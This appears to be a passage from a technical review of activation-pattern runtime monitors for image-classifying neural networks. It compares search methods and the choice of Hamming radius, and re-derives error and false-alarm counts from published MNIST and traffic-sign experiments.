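For training sets of ordinary size, the plain search may be hard to beat. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that warn when an AI system gives very different outputs for two similar inputs. This also requires finding all earlier inputs within a fixed radius. On about 48,800 census records, the plain search, which compares each new record with all earlier ones, took 0.69 ms per record, a tree took 1.21 ms and a method based on BDDs took 5.38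 ms. With 10.5 million records, few features and a large radius, the BDD method was the fastest, but it became the slowest as the number of features grew.

These results support using the plain search when there are 60,000 patterns, but they are only weak evidence against a prebuilt diagram. Gupta and colleagues measured distance by the largest difference in any single feature, and they had to update their diagram as each new record arrived, whereas a novelty monitor's diagram stays fixed after deployment.

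### A monitor in hardware

The dashes from the quantification step appear as "don't care" bits in *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026). The paper describes a monitor built on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, to detect corrupted network weights and unusual inputs. The monitor reduces each run of the network to eight measurements, such as the largest activation in one layer, and encodes them in 160 bits. The chip stores one pattern for each of ten classes, with some bits marked "don't care". An XOR marks where the encoded run differs from the pattern, a mask removes the differences at the don't-care bits, and the monitor warns if any differences remain.

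The decision takes two clock cycles of 7.32 ns each, or about 15 ns. This doesn't include calculating the eight measurements, which the prototype does in software on an ordinary processor. The ten patterns and the cut-offs for the measurements occupy 5,760 bits. The monitor is much better at detecting corrupted weights than novel inputs. With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

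Sateesan and Dushku first tried a Hamming check. To save memory, they stored five central 24-bit patterns instead of thousands, one for each training image. With so few centres, the radius had to cover the spread of the whole class. Keeping false alarms low required a radius of 10, and a single ball of that radius contains 27.1% of all 24-bit patterns. They found no radius that separated ordinary from abnormal inputs and abandoned the design.

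### Changing the radius afterwards

A diagram gives a yes-or-no result only for the radius it was built with, while a distance search returns a number that the developer can compare with any γ. For example, a developer who has measured the nearest distance once for 1,000 ordinary held-out images and 1,000 novel ones can try different values of γ on them without running the network again.

| Nearest distance | Ordinary images | Novel images | False-alarm rate with γ at this distance | Detection rate with γ at this distance |
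|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 40 | 30% | 96% |
| 1 | 180 | 90 | 12% | 87% |
| 2 | 70 | 150 | 5% | 72% |
| 3 | 30 | 220 | 2% | 50% |
| 4 or more | 20 | 500 | | |

The last two columns come from adding up the counts. At γ = 1, for instance, 70 + 30 + 20 = 120 of the ordinary images trigger a warning. The AUROC can be computed from the same counts. If the developer later decides that 5% false alarms are acceptable, they only need to change γ from 3 to 2.

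This advantage disappears if the program keeps only the verdicts. In one version of Olber and colleagues' detector, several layers, each with its own threshold, vote on whether an input is novel. They report no AUROC for that version because a majority vote provides no score for ranking the inputs.

A developer who prefers diagrams can still measure distances up to 3. Building the diagram for radius 3 also produces those for radii 0, 1 and 2, and the program can keep all four. The smallest radius whose diagram accepts a pattern is its distance to the nearest stored pattern, and if none accepts it, the distance is at least 4. With 21 neurons this takes at most 84 steps per image, but the monitor has to store four diagrams per class. Raising γ to 4 takes one more round of quantification, while lowering it requires a saved smaller diagram or a rebuild from the stored patterns.

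The distance search can also report which training image produced the nearest pattern, if the program keeps the images in the same order as the patterns. Someone investigating a warning can then look at that image. A diagram merges all the stored patterns, so it loses this information.

If a layer is small enough for a BDD, a developer can use both methods. The distance search is better for choosing γ. Once γ is fixed, a BDD built for that value can run on a device without a GPU.

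## Why the same radius means different things in different layers

The radius γ limits how many bits may flip, regardless of which ones. Some neurons flip whenever the light changes slightly, while others almost never do. In an early layer, a bit may represent an edge or a patch of colour, and in a late layer, something closer to an object part, such as a wheel. A radius of 3 can therefore be strict in one layer and lax in another, even if the patterns in both layers have the same length.

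### What one flipped bit changes

As long as no neuron switches, a ReLU network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Yahiaoui and colleagues derive their rank-one result by writing each layer as a weight matrix W followed by a diagonal matrix D. The diagonal of D has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The product of all these matrices is the matrix A that the network applies to the input. If a single neuron switches on, one entry of one D changes from 0 to 1, and the new matrix A′ satisfies

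$$A' - A = u\,v^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here v holds the combined weights from the input to that neuron, and u holds the combined weights from the neuron to the network's outputs. Suppose the neuron receives three inputs with weights 1, 0 and 3, and feeds two class scores with weights 2 and −1. Switching it on adds

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&6\\-1&0&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

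to the matrix. The rows are multiples of each other, which is what rank one means here. The switch can only push the two scores along a single line, by 2 and −1 times the neuron's value.

A low-rank change can still be large. If the neuron's value is 0.01, switching it on moves the scores by 0.02 and −0.01. If the value is 100, the scores move by 200 and −100, which could easily change the predicted class. The Hamming distance is 1 in both cases. The flipped neurons must therefore have small values for a small distance to be good evidence that the network treats two inputs alike.

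The lemma also concerns patterns over all the neurons in the network, but a Hamming monitor usually records only one layer. Two inputs with the same pattern in that layer can have different patterns in every earlier layer, so the matrices the network applies to them can differ by a much higher rank.

### Distance can fall as inputs move apart

In *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025) recorded activation patterns at steps along a straight line from one input to another. The Hamming distance to the starting pattern can fall along the way in a network with two or more hidden layers, but it can never fall within the first hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each neuron's flat boundary at most once.

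A network with a single input x is enough to show this. Its first layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its second layer has one neuron, which adds their outputs and subtracts 1, so it is on when x is below −1 or above 1.

| x | First layer | Second layer | Distance from the start, both layers | Distance from the start, second layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
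| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

As the input moves from 0.5 to 2, it gets farther from the start, but the Hamming distance drops. A monitor on the second layer can't distinguish 2 from −2 because the network has in effect folded the line at 0.

To measure folding, Lewandowski and colleagues divide the largest distance from the start by the total number of flips along the path, and subtract the result from 1. The measure is 0 exactly when no neuron flips more than once. They applied it to paths between handwritten digits from MNIST. About 35% of the paths showed some folding in networks with two layers of 30 neurons, and about 97% did in networks with two layers of 300. The amount of folding hardly changed, though. A path counts as folded if even one neuron flips back, which is more likely with ten times as many neurons.

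Depth mattered more. Among networks with 60 hidden neurons in total, the deeper ones reached higher peak values, and the correlation between depth and peak value was 0.987 for the random seed that gave the best-performing networks. This is weak evidence because it comes from one favourable seed and a handful of architectures, but it suggests caution about reusing a shallow network's radius in a deep one.

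Yahiaoui and colleagues interpret folds as invariances that the network has learned, and networks that trained poorly folded much less, so folding isn't a defect. Although a red car and a blue car are far apart in pixels, a useful classifier gives them similar patterns, which allows a late-layer monitor to accept cars in new colours. However, nothing in training prevents a fold from also giving a scooter a pattern similar to a car's. A large distance at least shows that the layer responded differently to two inputs, but a small one may mean either that they are similar or only that the network discards whatever distinguishes them.

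Lewandowski and colleagues point out that in deeper layers, the patterns of neighbouring regions of the input space can differ in more than one bit. A tiny change to an ordinary image can then take its pattern past radius 1.

Yahiaoui and colleagues expect early layers to keep similar raw inputs close together, and late layers to bring together inputs that the network treats alike. Tolerance in an early layer would then allow for small differences in pixels, and two photographs of the same car from different angles may well differ by more than that. In a late layer, it allows for differences in the features that the network uses to choose a class.

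### Unstable neurons

A neuron flips easily when its sum lies close to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is zero and five neurons have sums 1.9, 0.4, −0.8, −2.1 and −0.3, which give the pattern 11000. If noise can shift each sum by up to 0.5, only the second and fifth neurons can flip, giving four possible patterns. A monitor needs a radius of 2 to cover all four, but it then accepts 16 patterns, including some in which the fourth neuron switches on, which this noise cannot cause.

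In a whole layer the waste is much greater. Suppose a monitor has stored the pattern of an ordinary image, and the same image comes in again with some noise. Of the 40 monitored neurons, 36 flip with probability 0.005 and 4 flip with probability 0.3, all independently. The exact check accepts the noisy view only if nothing flips, which has probability

$$0.995^{36}\times 0.7^{4}\approx 0.835\times 0.240\approx 0.20.$$

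The other acceptance rates in the table come from the same kind of calculation. They don't include the chance that the noisy pattern matches some other stored pattern.

| Monitor | Noisy views accepted | Patterns accepted per stored pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 20% | 1 |
| Radius 1 | 58% | 41 |
| Radius 2 | 87% | 821 |
| Radius 3 | 98% | 10,701 |
| Exact check, ignoring the 4 unstable neurons | 83% | 16 |
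| Radius 1, ignoring the 4 unstable neurons | 99% | 592 |

Ignoring the four unstable neurons gives almost the same acceptance rate as radius 2 with about a fiftieth of the patterns. Ignoring them and allowing one flip among the rest gives a higher acceptance rate than radius 3 with fewer patterns. On average 1.38 bits flip per view, 1.2 of them in the four unstable neurons, so most of the tolerance goes to neurons that carry little information about whether the image is the same. Under these assumptions, a flip in a stable neuron should count about six times as much as a flip in an unstable one, but plain Hamming distance counts them equally. The weight for a neuron that flips with probability p is log((1 − p)/p), which is 5.3 for a stable neuron and 0.85 for an unstable one.

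The comparison leaves out novel inputs. If the four unstable neurons are the ones that respond to a scooter's single headlight, a monitor that ignores them may fail to detect the scooter. A neuron that never flips on ordinary images does not help the monitor if it never flips on novel ones either.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* ignores unstable neurons separately for each training image, so a neuron can be ignored for one image and checked for another. It calculates bounds on the values each neuron can reach when the image, or an earlier layer's output, changes by a limited amount. The monitor stores a 1 if the whole range lies above the cut-off, a 0 if none of it does, and a "don't care" mark if the range crosses the cut-off. In the five-neuron example, the stored pattern would be 1-00-, which matches exactly the four patterns that the noise can produce.

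### Neurons that flip together

Neurons in the same layer often respond to related features, so they often don't flip independently. Suppose the four unstable neurons all react to the same shadow, so that they flip together with probability 0.3 and otherwise none of them flips. Each neuron flips as often as before, but the acceptance rates are quite different.

| Radius | Independent flips | Joint flips |
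|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 58% |
| 1 | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | 87% | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | 70% |
| 4 | over 99% | 95% |

A developer who raised the radius from 1 to 3 would see almost no improvement and might reasonably stop there, although most of the remaining warnings disappear at radius 4. The developer couldn't detect this drop from flip rates measured one neuron at a time. Ignoring the four neurons still gives 83% in both cases.

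Groups like this also give some features more weight in the distance than others, without anyone intending it. If ten neurons respond to shadows and one responds to the shape of the wheels, a new shadow adds ten to the distance and a new wheel shape adds one. A monitor with radius 3 would then reject an input because of a harmless shadow but accept one with a new wheel shape, which is the more interesting change. Sateesan and Dushku decided against summed distances for their hardware monitor for a related reason, which is that a sum can dilute one abnormal measurement among several that stay close to normal. Corrupted weights, for example, mainly produced unusually large internal activations.

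Correlations between neurons also help detect novelty, and tolerance makes the monitor ignore some of them. Cheng and colleagues show in the 2023 tutorial that checking each neuron separately accepts an input whose values are individually normal but never occur together. An activation pattern records the combination, so the exact check can reject such an input. Suppose two neurons are always both on or both off for cars, so the stored patterns contain 11 or 00 at these positions. The exact check rejects any car whose pattern has 10 there. At radius 1, the monitor accepts that car if the rest of its pattern matches a stored one, so a mismatch between the two neurons is no longer enough for rejection.

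### Which neurons to monitor

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed choosing neurons by their influence on the class score. For a class c, they calculate how much the score of c changes when a neuron's value changes slightly, and keep the neurons for which this derivative is large, whether positive or negative. In the last hidden layer, the derivative is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class score.

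A monitor that leaves out a neuron accepts either value for it. The stop-sign monitor covers 21 of 84 neurons, so each stored pattern stands for 2⁶³ patterns of the full layer, about nine quintillion, even at radius 0. The choice of γ looks like a small adjustment by comparison. Radius 2 on 21 selected neurons therefore gives a very different monitor from radius 2 on all 84, although the pattern count is not a miss rate.

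A large weight amplifies a neuron's value, but doesn't necessarily make the neuron stable or informative. A neuron with weight 2 whose value stays between 0 and 0.1 changes the class score by at most 0.2. It may also flip constantly, because its value is always near the cut-off. A neuron with weight 0.5 and values up to 10 can change the score by 5, but the rule ranks it below the first one. The 2018 paper doesn't compare its selection with a random one, so we can't tell from its results whether the rule helps or whether any 21 neurons would do about as well.

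The 2023 tutorial instead describes selecting neurons by stability. The method keeps neurons whose sum before ReLU is always above zero, or always below zero, for the training images of a class. At run time it counts how many of these neurons fall outside their recorded bounds and warns if there are too many. This resembles a Hamming check with one stored pattern per class. It leaves out neurons that vary within a class and so use up the radius. Taken literally, though, the condition is strict enough to exclude a neuron that is on for 99.5% of 6,000 training images, because it is off for the other 30.

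Neither rule measures how often a neuron flips on novel inputs. Measuring this would require examples of such inputs, and a neuron that flips on one kind may not flip on another.

### One bit per channel

Each channel of a convolutional layer is a grid of values that shows how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. In its last block, VGG-16 has 512 channels of 14 × 14 values, or 100,352 values per image. Using one bit per value would make the pattern very long and make the distance depend on position. If a car in the image moves a few pixels to the left, many bits flip even though the network detects the same features. Yahiaoui and colleagues give this sensitivity to shifts as a reason for summarising each channel.

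Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to its maximum or its average, then convert that number to a bit using a cut-off. The two can differ a lot. A channel with a response of 9 at one position and 0 at the other 195 has a maximum of 9 and an average of about 0.05. They place the cut-off at a percentile p so that weak responses become 0. With p = 90, only the strongest become 1.

Their paper describes the percentile in two ways that are not equivalent. In the text, it is a percentile of the values within a single pattern, so p = 90 sets the strongest tenth of the channels to 1 for every image. If no values tie at the cut-off, all patterns have the same number of ones. Two such patterns always differ in an even number of bits, so radius 3 accepts the same patterns as radius 2. In the formula, each channel has its own percentile over a data set, so p = 90 turns each channel on for about a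 tenth of the images. The number of ones can then vary between images, so odd distances can occur.

The percentile changes the scale of the distance under either description. Two unrelated 512-bit patterns differ in about 92 positions (18%) at p = 90, but in about 215 (42%) at p = 30. A radius of 80 is therefore close to the distance between unrelated patterns at p = 90 and well below it at p = 30.

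The percentile also affects which novel inputs the monitor can detect. In *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues report the accuracy of a distance threshold at the fifth layer of a VGG-16 network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Accuracy is the share of images the threshold correctly labels as ordinary or novel, so guessing would give 50% with equal numbers of each.

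| Cut-off | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile 30 | 83% | 67% |
| Percentile 90 | 64% | 79% |

A developer who tuned the cut-off on handwritten digits would choose percentile 30 and lose 12 points on noise, while one who tuned it on noise would lose 19 points on digits. The layer, network and training images are the same in both cases, so good results on one kind of out-of-distribution input can be a poor predictor of results on another.

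The supplement reports no single best layer or configuration. Its four examples of very good separation, with accuracies from 90% to 100%, come from layers 1, 9, 10 and 12 of different networks. Three of the four use the average of each channel, although the main paper recommends the maximum as the default. Because these examples were selected for their success, they show that good settings exist for particular pairs of data sets, but not that a developer could find them without knowing the novel inputs.

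### More than one bit per neuron

To record more of a neuron's value, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* proposes two bits per neuron, which can encode four intervals as 00, 01, 10 and 11, from lowest to highest. This works in the paper, where the monitor only checks whether the whole code is in its stored set. But adding a Hamming radius gives strange results, because the neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are two intervals apart, differ in only one.

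A thermometer code avoids the problem by using one bit per cut-off, set to 1 if the value is above that cut-off. The four intervals become 000, 001, 011 and 111, so each higher interval has one more 1.

| Change in the neuron's value | Distance with two bits | Distance with a thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest interval to second | 1 | 1 |
| Second to third | 2 | 1 |
| Third to highest | 1 | 1 |
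| Lowest to third | 1 | 2 |
| Second to highest | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest to highest | 2 | 3 |

When two bits encode four intervals, moving from the second interval to the third changes two bits, but jumping from the lowest to the third changes only one. Cheng and colleagues describe this in their tutorial as Hamming distance losing its physical interpretation. Reordering the codes can't fix this, because the lowest and highest intervals should be at distance 3 and two-bit codes can differ in at most two positions.

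With a thermometer code, the distance for one neuron is the number of cut-offs between the two values. Suppose the cut-offs are 0, 1 and 10, and two active neurons have values 1.9 and 0.4 for one image and 190 and 40 for another. With one bit per neuron, the two patterns are identical. With the thermometer code, the first neuron changes from 011 to 111 and the second from 001 to 111, so the distance is 3 and a monitor with radius 2 can distinguish the images.

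A thermometer code needs more bits, one for each cut-off. Forty neurons with three cut-offs each take 120 bits, and 84 neurons take 252, which exceeds the practical limit of about 200 variables for a decision diagram. Many bit strings, such as those containing 101 for one neuron, can never occur, so the usual ball sizes overstate how many possible patterns each increase in the radius adds. The Hamming distance also corresponds to the size of a change only if the cut-offs are evenly spaced. Sateesan and Dushku use a thermometer code with 20 cut-offs for each of their eight measurements, placed at the upper and lower limits of the ten classes. Where several classes have similar limits, the cut-offs are close together, and a small change can flip many bits. This doesn't affect their monitor, which checks whether each measurement lies within its class's range instead of counting flips.

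### Combining several layers

Different layers can be sensitive to different kinds of novelty. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested this with a monitor that checks neuron values and channel summaries against recorded intervals. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, they started with the last hidden layer and gradually added convolutional layers. Against very different images, such as house numbers and textures, the AUROC rose from 83.5% to 89.9% with the largest selection of layers. Against photographs similar to the training data but from other classes, it fell from 79.6% to 76.2%. On CIFAR-10, the gain on very different images was smaller, and the result on similar ones hardly changed. Low-level statistics help when new images look different from the training data, but add noise when they look similar. The same reasoning applies to a Hamming monitor, although its distances might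 behave differently.

A single radius over a joined pattern would be a poor way to combine layers. VGG-16 has convolutional layers with 64 to 512 channels and fully connected layers with 4,096 neurons, and the longest layers could dominate the count. Olber and colleagues instead give each layer its own percentile and its own radius, and they try two ways of combining the results. One subtracts each layer's radius from its nearest distance, after scaling both, and adds up the differences:

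$$\text{score} = \sum_{l}\left(d_l^{\text{scaled}} - \gamma_l^{\text{scaled}}\right).$$

One way to combine layers is to subtract each layer's radius from its distance, divide by the layer's number of bits, and add the results. Another is to take a majority vote over an odd number of layers. The two methods can disagree. Suppose three layers have 64, 256 and 512 bits, with radii of 10, 40 and 80, and a new image has distances of 20, 30 and 60. The scaled differences are 0.16, −0.04 and −0.04, so their sum is positive and a monitor with a threshold of zero warns. In the vote, two of the three layers accept the image, so the monitor does not warn. One layer with an extreme difference can outweigh the others in the sum but not in the vote, which counts only whether each distance exceeds its radius.

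The table gives Olber and colleagues' average accuracy when they chose the layers that performed best on validation images.

| Layers | VGG-16, sum | VGG-16, vote | ResNet-50, sum | ResNet-50, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.4% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 80.9% | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| 9 | 82.2% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Using more layers clearly improved only the majority vote on VGG-16, by 3.7 points. It made little difference on ResNet-50, and the sum did slightly better than the vote throughout. Voting would help far more if the layers' errors were independent. Three such layers, each with false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, would produce a false majority on only 0.7%. But each layer works on the output of earlier ones, so an unusual shadow that disturbs one layer is likely to disturb the next.

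A stricter alternative is to warn as soon as any layer exceeds its radius, as Sateesan and Dushku do with their eight measurements. Normal layers then can't mask an abnormal one, but every layer adds its own false alarms. Sateesan and Dushku split the permitted false-alarm rate equally, so with a total of 1%, each measurement may cause 0.125%. With nine layers, each would be limited to about 0.11%. That may require a much larger radius in every layer, which would make each layer detect less on its own.

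## False alarms and caught errors in the first experiments

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of the radius using two small image classifiers. The first recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST and has two convolutional layers, fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons, and ten outputs. The second recognises the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and has two convolutional layers, fully connected layers of 240 and 84 neurons, and 43 outputs. The digit network classified 98.81% of its validation images correctly, and the traffic-sign network 96.73%.

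Both monitors check neurons in the last layer before the outputs. The digit monitor uses all 40. For traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor for the stop sign only, using the 21 of 84 neurons with the most influence on the stop-sign score. Monitoring the whole layer might not have been practical. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) reused both network designs in *Outside the Box* and ran out of memory (8 GB) while building the monitor for all 84 neurons. Their 40-neuron monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images.

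### The published percentages

At each radius, Cheng and colleagues recorded the share of validation images that the monitor flagged and the share of those flagged images that the network had misclassified. The second share is the monitor's precision at catching errors, so a false alarm here is a warning on an image that the network classified correctly.

| γ | Digits: images flagged | Digits: precision | Stop signs: images flagged | Stop signs: precision |
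|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The figures in every column look better at larger radii. Cheng and colleagues point out that, if operating conditions matched the validation data, the digit monitor with radius 2 would give no warning on 99.4% of images, and nearly a third of its warnings would be for misclassified images. The stop-sign monitor with radius 3 would give no warning on 95.42% of images, and more than half of its warnings would be for misclassified images. These figures do not include the number of misclassified images that each monitor misses.

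### Digits: most of the caught errors disappear

The number of false alarms can be calculated from the published figures. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate of 1.19% means 119 errors, and a warning rate of 7.66% means 766 warnings. Of those warnings, 82 (10.70%) were for misclassified images, and the other 684 were false alarms. These counts are not in the paper, but they fit its percentages closely. At radius 2, for example, 19 errors in 60 warnings give the reported 31.67%, while 18 or 20 errors would give 30% or 33.3%.

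| γ | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of the 119 errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% | 1.01% |

Precision triples between radius 0 and radius 2, but the share of errors the monitor catches falls from two thirds to less than one sixth. The last column is perhaps the most useful for somebody relying on the network's answers. Without any monitor, 1.19% of the answers are wrong. Among answers that pass the exact check, only 0.40% are wrong. At radius 2 the figure is 1.01%, so passing the monitor there gives little extra reason to trust an answer.

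Cheng and colleagues claim in their abstract that the monitors report a significant portion of misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. For digits, this is a fair description of radius 1, where the monitor catches 37% of the errors and flags 1.6% of the correctly classified images. It fits radius 2, which they single out for discussion, less well, because the false-positive rate is 0.4% but the monitor catches only 16% of the errors.

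The distance itself is clearly informative. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the counts gives the number of images at each nearest distance.

| Nearest distance | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The error rate rises with each step in distance, and images three or more bits from a stored pattern are about 80 times as likely to be misclassified as images that match one. The 60 images the monitor picked include 19 errors, compared with about 0.7 expected in a random sample of that size. The AUROC is about 0.82 when misclassified images take the place of novel ones.

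Most of the errors are close to the stored patterns. The 37 errors at distance 0 have the same pattern as some training image that the network correctly assigned to the same digit, so no choice of γ can catch them. Another 38 errors are one bit away. Correctly classified images far outnumber errors, so they are the majority even at distances where errors are heavily over-represented. At distance 1, for instance, 527 of the 565 images are correctly classified. Compared with γ = 0, setting γ = 1 removes those 527 false alarms but also misses the 38 errors.

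### Stop signs: a better exchange, on very few images

Cheng and colleagues don't give the number of images in the stop-sign experiment, but the percentages almost determine it. A precision of 54.54% is 6 out of 11, and unless there were many hundreds of warnings, their number must be a multiple of 11. If 11 warnings are 4.58% of the images, there were 240 images. That total also turns all the other percentages into whole numbers. (A total of 480 with every count doubled would fit too. The complete GTSRB test set of 12,630 images would not.)

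| γ | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Radius 3 keeps six of the eight stop-sign errors that the exact check caught. The share of all errors caught can't be calculated from the network's error rate, as it was for the digits, because that rate of 3.27% is an average over all 43 classes and the network may do better or worse on stop signs. Applied to the 240 images, the rate gives 7.8 errors, but the exact check already catches 8. Radius 3 would catch 75% of the errors if the network made only those 8, and 38% if it made 16.

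The exact check flags a much larger share of images for traffic signs than for digits, although the patterns are only about half as long and should therefore repeat more often. A likely reason is scarce training data. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, while GTSRB has 39,209 for 43 classes, or about 900 per class on average. Many of those are near-duplicates. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) reports that the images come from video recorded while driving, with 30 images of each physical sign as the car approached it. So 900 images show only about 30 different signs and cover few of the possible variations in light, dirt and viewing angle.

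### What each step costs

The two experiments differ most in how many caught errors the monitor loses for each false alarm it avoids.

| Step | Digits: false alarms removed | Digits: caught errors lost | Stop signs: false alarms removed | Stop signs: caught errors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ from 0 to 1 | 527 | 38 | 42 | 1 |
| γ from 1 to 2 | 116 | 25 | 19 | 0 |
| γ from 2 to 3 | not reported | not reported | 5 | 1 |

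Going from the exact check to radius 2 works well for stop signs, where it removes 61 of 71 false alarms and loses one of 8 caught errors. For digits, the same change removes a slightly larger share of false alarms, 643 of 684, but loses 63 of 82 caught errors.

For digits, the trade-off also gets worse as the radius grows. The first increase removes about 14 false alarms for each additional error missed, and the second removes fewer than five. If missing an error is as bad as ten false alarms, only the first increase is worthwhile. By the same weighting, the stop-sign monitor should use radius 2, since going to 3 removes only five more false alarms and misses another error.

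Precision rises at each of these steps, including the ones that make the monitor worse under those costs. At the second step for digits, 18% of the warnings that disappeared were justified, against 32% of those that remained, so precision rose even though the monitor lost 25 of its 44 caught errors. A developer who looks only at precision will therefore tend to choose a radius that is too large. The rule that Cheng and colleagues suggest for when to stop enlarging the radius also relies on precision.

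It is unclear why the results for stop signs are so much better, because the experiments differ in the data, the network, the number of monitored neurons and the number of classes. The 21 selected neurons may separate errors from correct answers better than a full layer would. The difference may also be mostly luck, given the small sample.

### How far the stop-sign figures can be trusted

The precision of 54.54% comes from 11 warnings, 6 of which caught errors. Its 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 79% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. One fewer caught error would have lowered the precision to 45%, and one more would have raised it to 64%. At radius 2, 7 of 17 warnings caught errors, and the interval is about 22% to 64%. The apparent improvement from 41% to 55% is therefore very weak evidence that the third step improves precision.

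Even these intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent images. At 30 images per sign, 240 images would show only eight physical stop signs. One sign half hidden by a branch, or photographed against the sun, could account for all eight caught errors, which would then be closer to one independent observation than to eight. That sign's images would probably have similar patterns, all far from the stored ones, which would also explain why the monitor lost so few errors as the radius grew.

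Cheng and colleagues also don't specify whether the 240 images are those that show stop signs or those that the network labels as stop signs, but the number suggests the former. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all 30 images of a sign together when they split the data, so a set of images that show stop signs should contain a multiple of 30, whereas a set that the network labels as stop signs could have any size. If the images do show stop signs, the errors in the table are stop signs that the network took for something else. In operation, the monitor for the predicted class would check those images. The stop-sign monitor would instead check other signs that the network mistook for stop signs, and the table wouldn't show how often it catches them.

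The digit figures are much more reliable. With 119 errors, the interval for the share caught is about 60% to 77% at radius 0 and 10% to 24% at radius 2, so the drop is not due to sampling chance. But the figures come from one trained network, and another training run could well produce patterns that repeat more or less often.

The published results for both data sets come from the same validation images used to choose the radius. The results for the chosen radius are therefore likely to be slightly better than they would be on new images. This effect should be small for digits, with 10,000 images and only three or four candidate radii, but it might not be small for the other data set, which produced only 11 warnings.

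### What the experiments left out

Cheng and colleagues did not compare the monitor with any other way of catching errors. Two years earlier, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had recommended testing every new detector against a threshold on the network's own confidence. Such a threshold takes almost no extra computation. An AUROC of 0.82 is respectable in isolation, but there is little reason to build the monitor if low confidence catches the same errors with fewer false alarms. The monitor could still be worth adding if it caught errors that the network makes confidently. The published percentages don't show whether either is the case.

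The two experiments also included no novel inputs, since every image came from the same collection as the training data. The 69% of errors caught on digits therefore does not measure how often the monitor detects novel inputs. Henzinger and colleagues later tested the digit monitor on classes they had left out of training.

Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that their reading of the precision figures assumes no shift between validation and operation, which is awkward for a monitor meant to detect such shifts. Precision could rise or fall under a shift. If unknown kinds of signs appear, the network misclassifies all of them, so every warning about them is justified and precision rises. If it snows and the network still reads the signs correctly, the snow may cause many new patterns, and the resulting false warnings lower precision.

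The most realistic application in the 2018 paper is a system for motorway driving that picks out the car ahead. Its network receives the lane boundaries and a box around each detected vehicle, and it outputs the number of the box with the car ahead or a special value for "none". Cheng and colleagues report that they tried the monitor on this network, but they do not give the share of images it flagged, its precision or the radius they used. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, describe the same kind of network in more detail and mention that a proprietary version of their toolkit helped to improve a motorway driving component that Audi developed. They give no monitoring results either. The public code for *nn-dependability-kit* includes notebooks for monitoring on MNIST and GTSRB, and other researchers could start from these to measure the missing error counts.

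## Ways of choosing the radius

Cheng and colleagues judged each radius by how often a warning coincided with an error. A developer can also choose the radius based on a tolerable number of false alarms, examples of novel inputs, or how serious each kind of mistake is. These approaches can give quite different values of γ on the same data.

### Enlarging until warnings coincide with errors

The 2018 procedure needs labelled validation images from the same distribution as the images in operation. The developer sets the radius γ to 0, runs the monitor on the validation images and calculates its precision, then repeats the test with γ raised by one each time until an image that triggers a warning is "likely" to be misclassified. Cheng and colleagues don't say how likely, so the procedure has no definite stopping point.

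If "likely" means more than half the time, the stop-sign monitor meets this standard at radius 3, where its precision is 55%. The digit monitor has a precision of only 32% at radius 2. The developer could increase the radius further, but 60 warnings remain at radius 2, and each increase leaves fewer from which to estimate the precision. Once no validation image triggers a warning, the precision is undefined.

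A fixed precision target also requires a larger γ when the network is more accurate. Suppose a monitor flags 50% of misclassified images and 2% of correctly classified ones. If the network misclassifies 300 of 10,000 images, the monitor flags 150 errors and 194 correct answers, a precision of 44%. If a more accurate network misclassifies only 100, the monitor flags 50 errors and 198 correct answers at the same rates, and precision drops to 20%. A developer who wants 40% precision would keep γ unchanged for the first network and raise it for the second, although the monitor separates errors from correct answers equally well in both.

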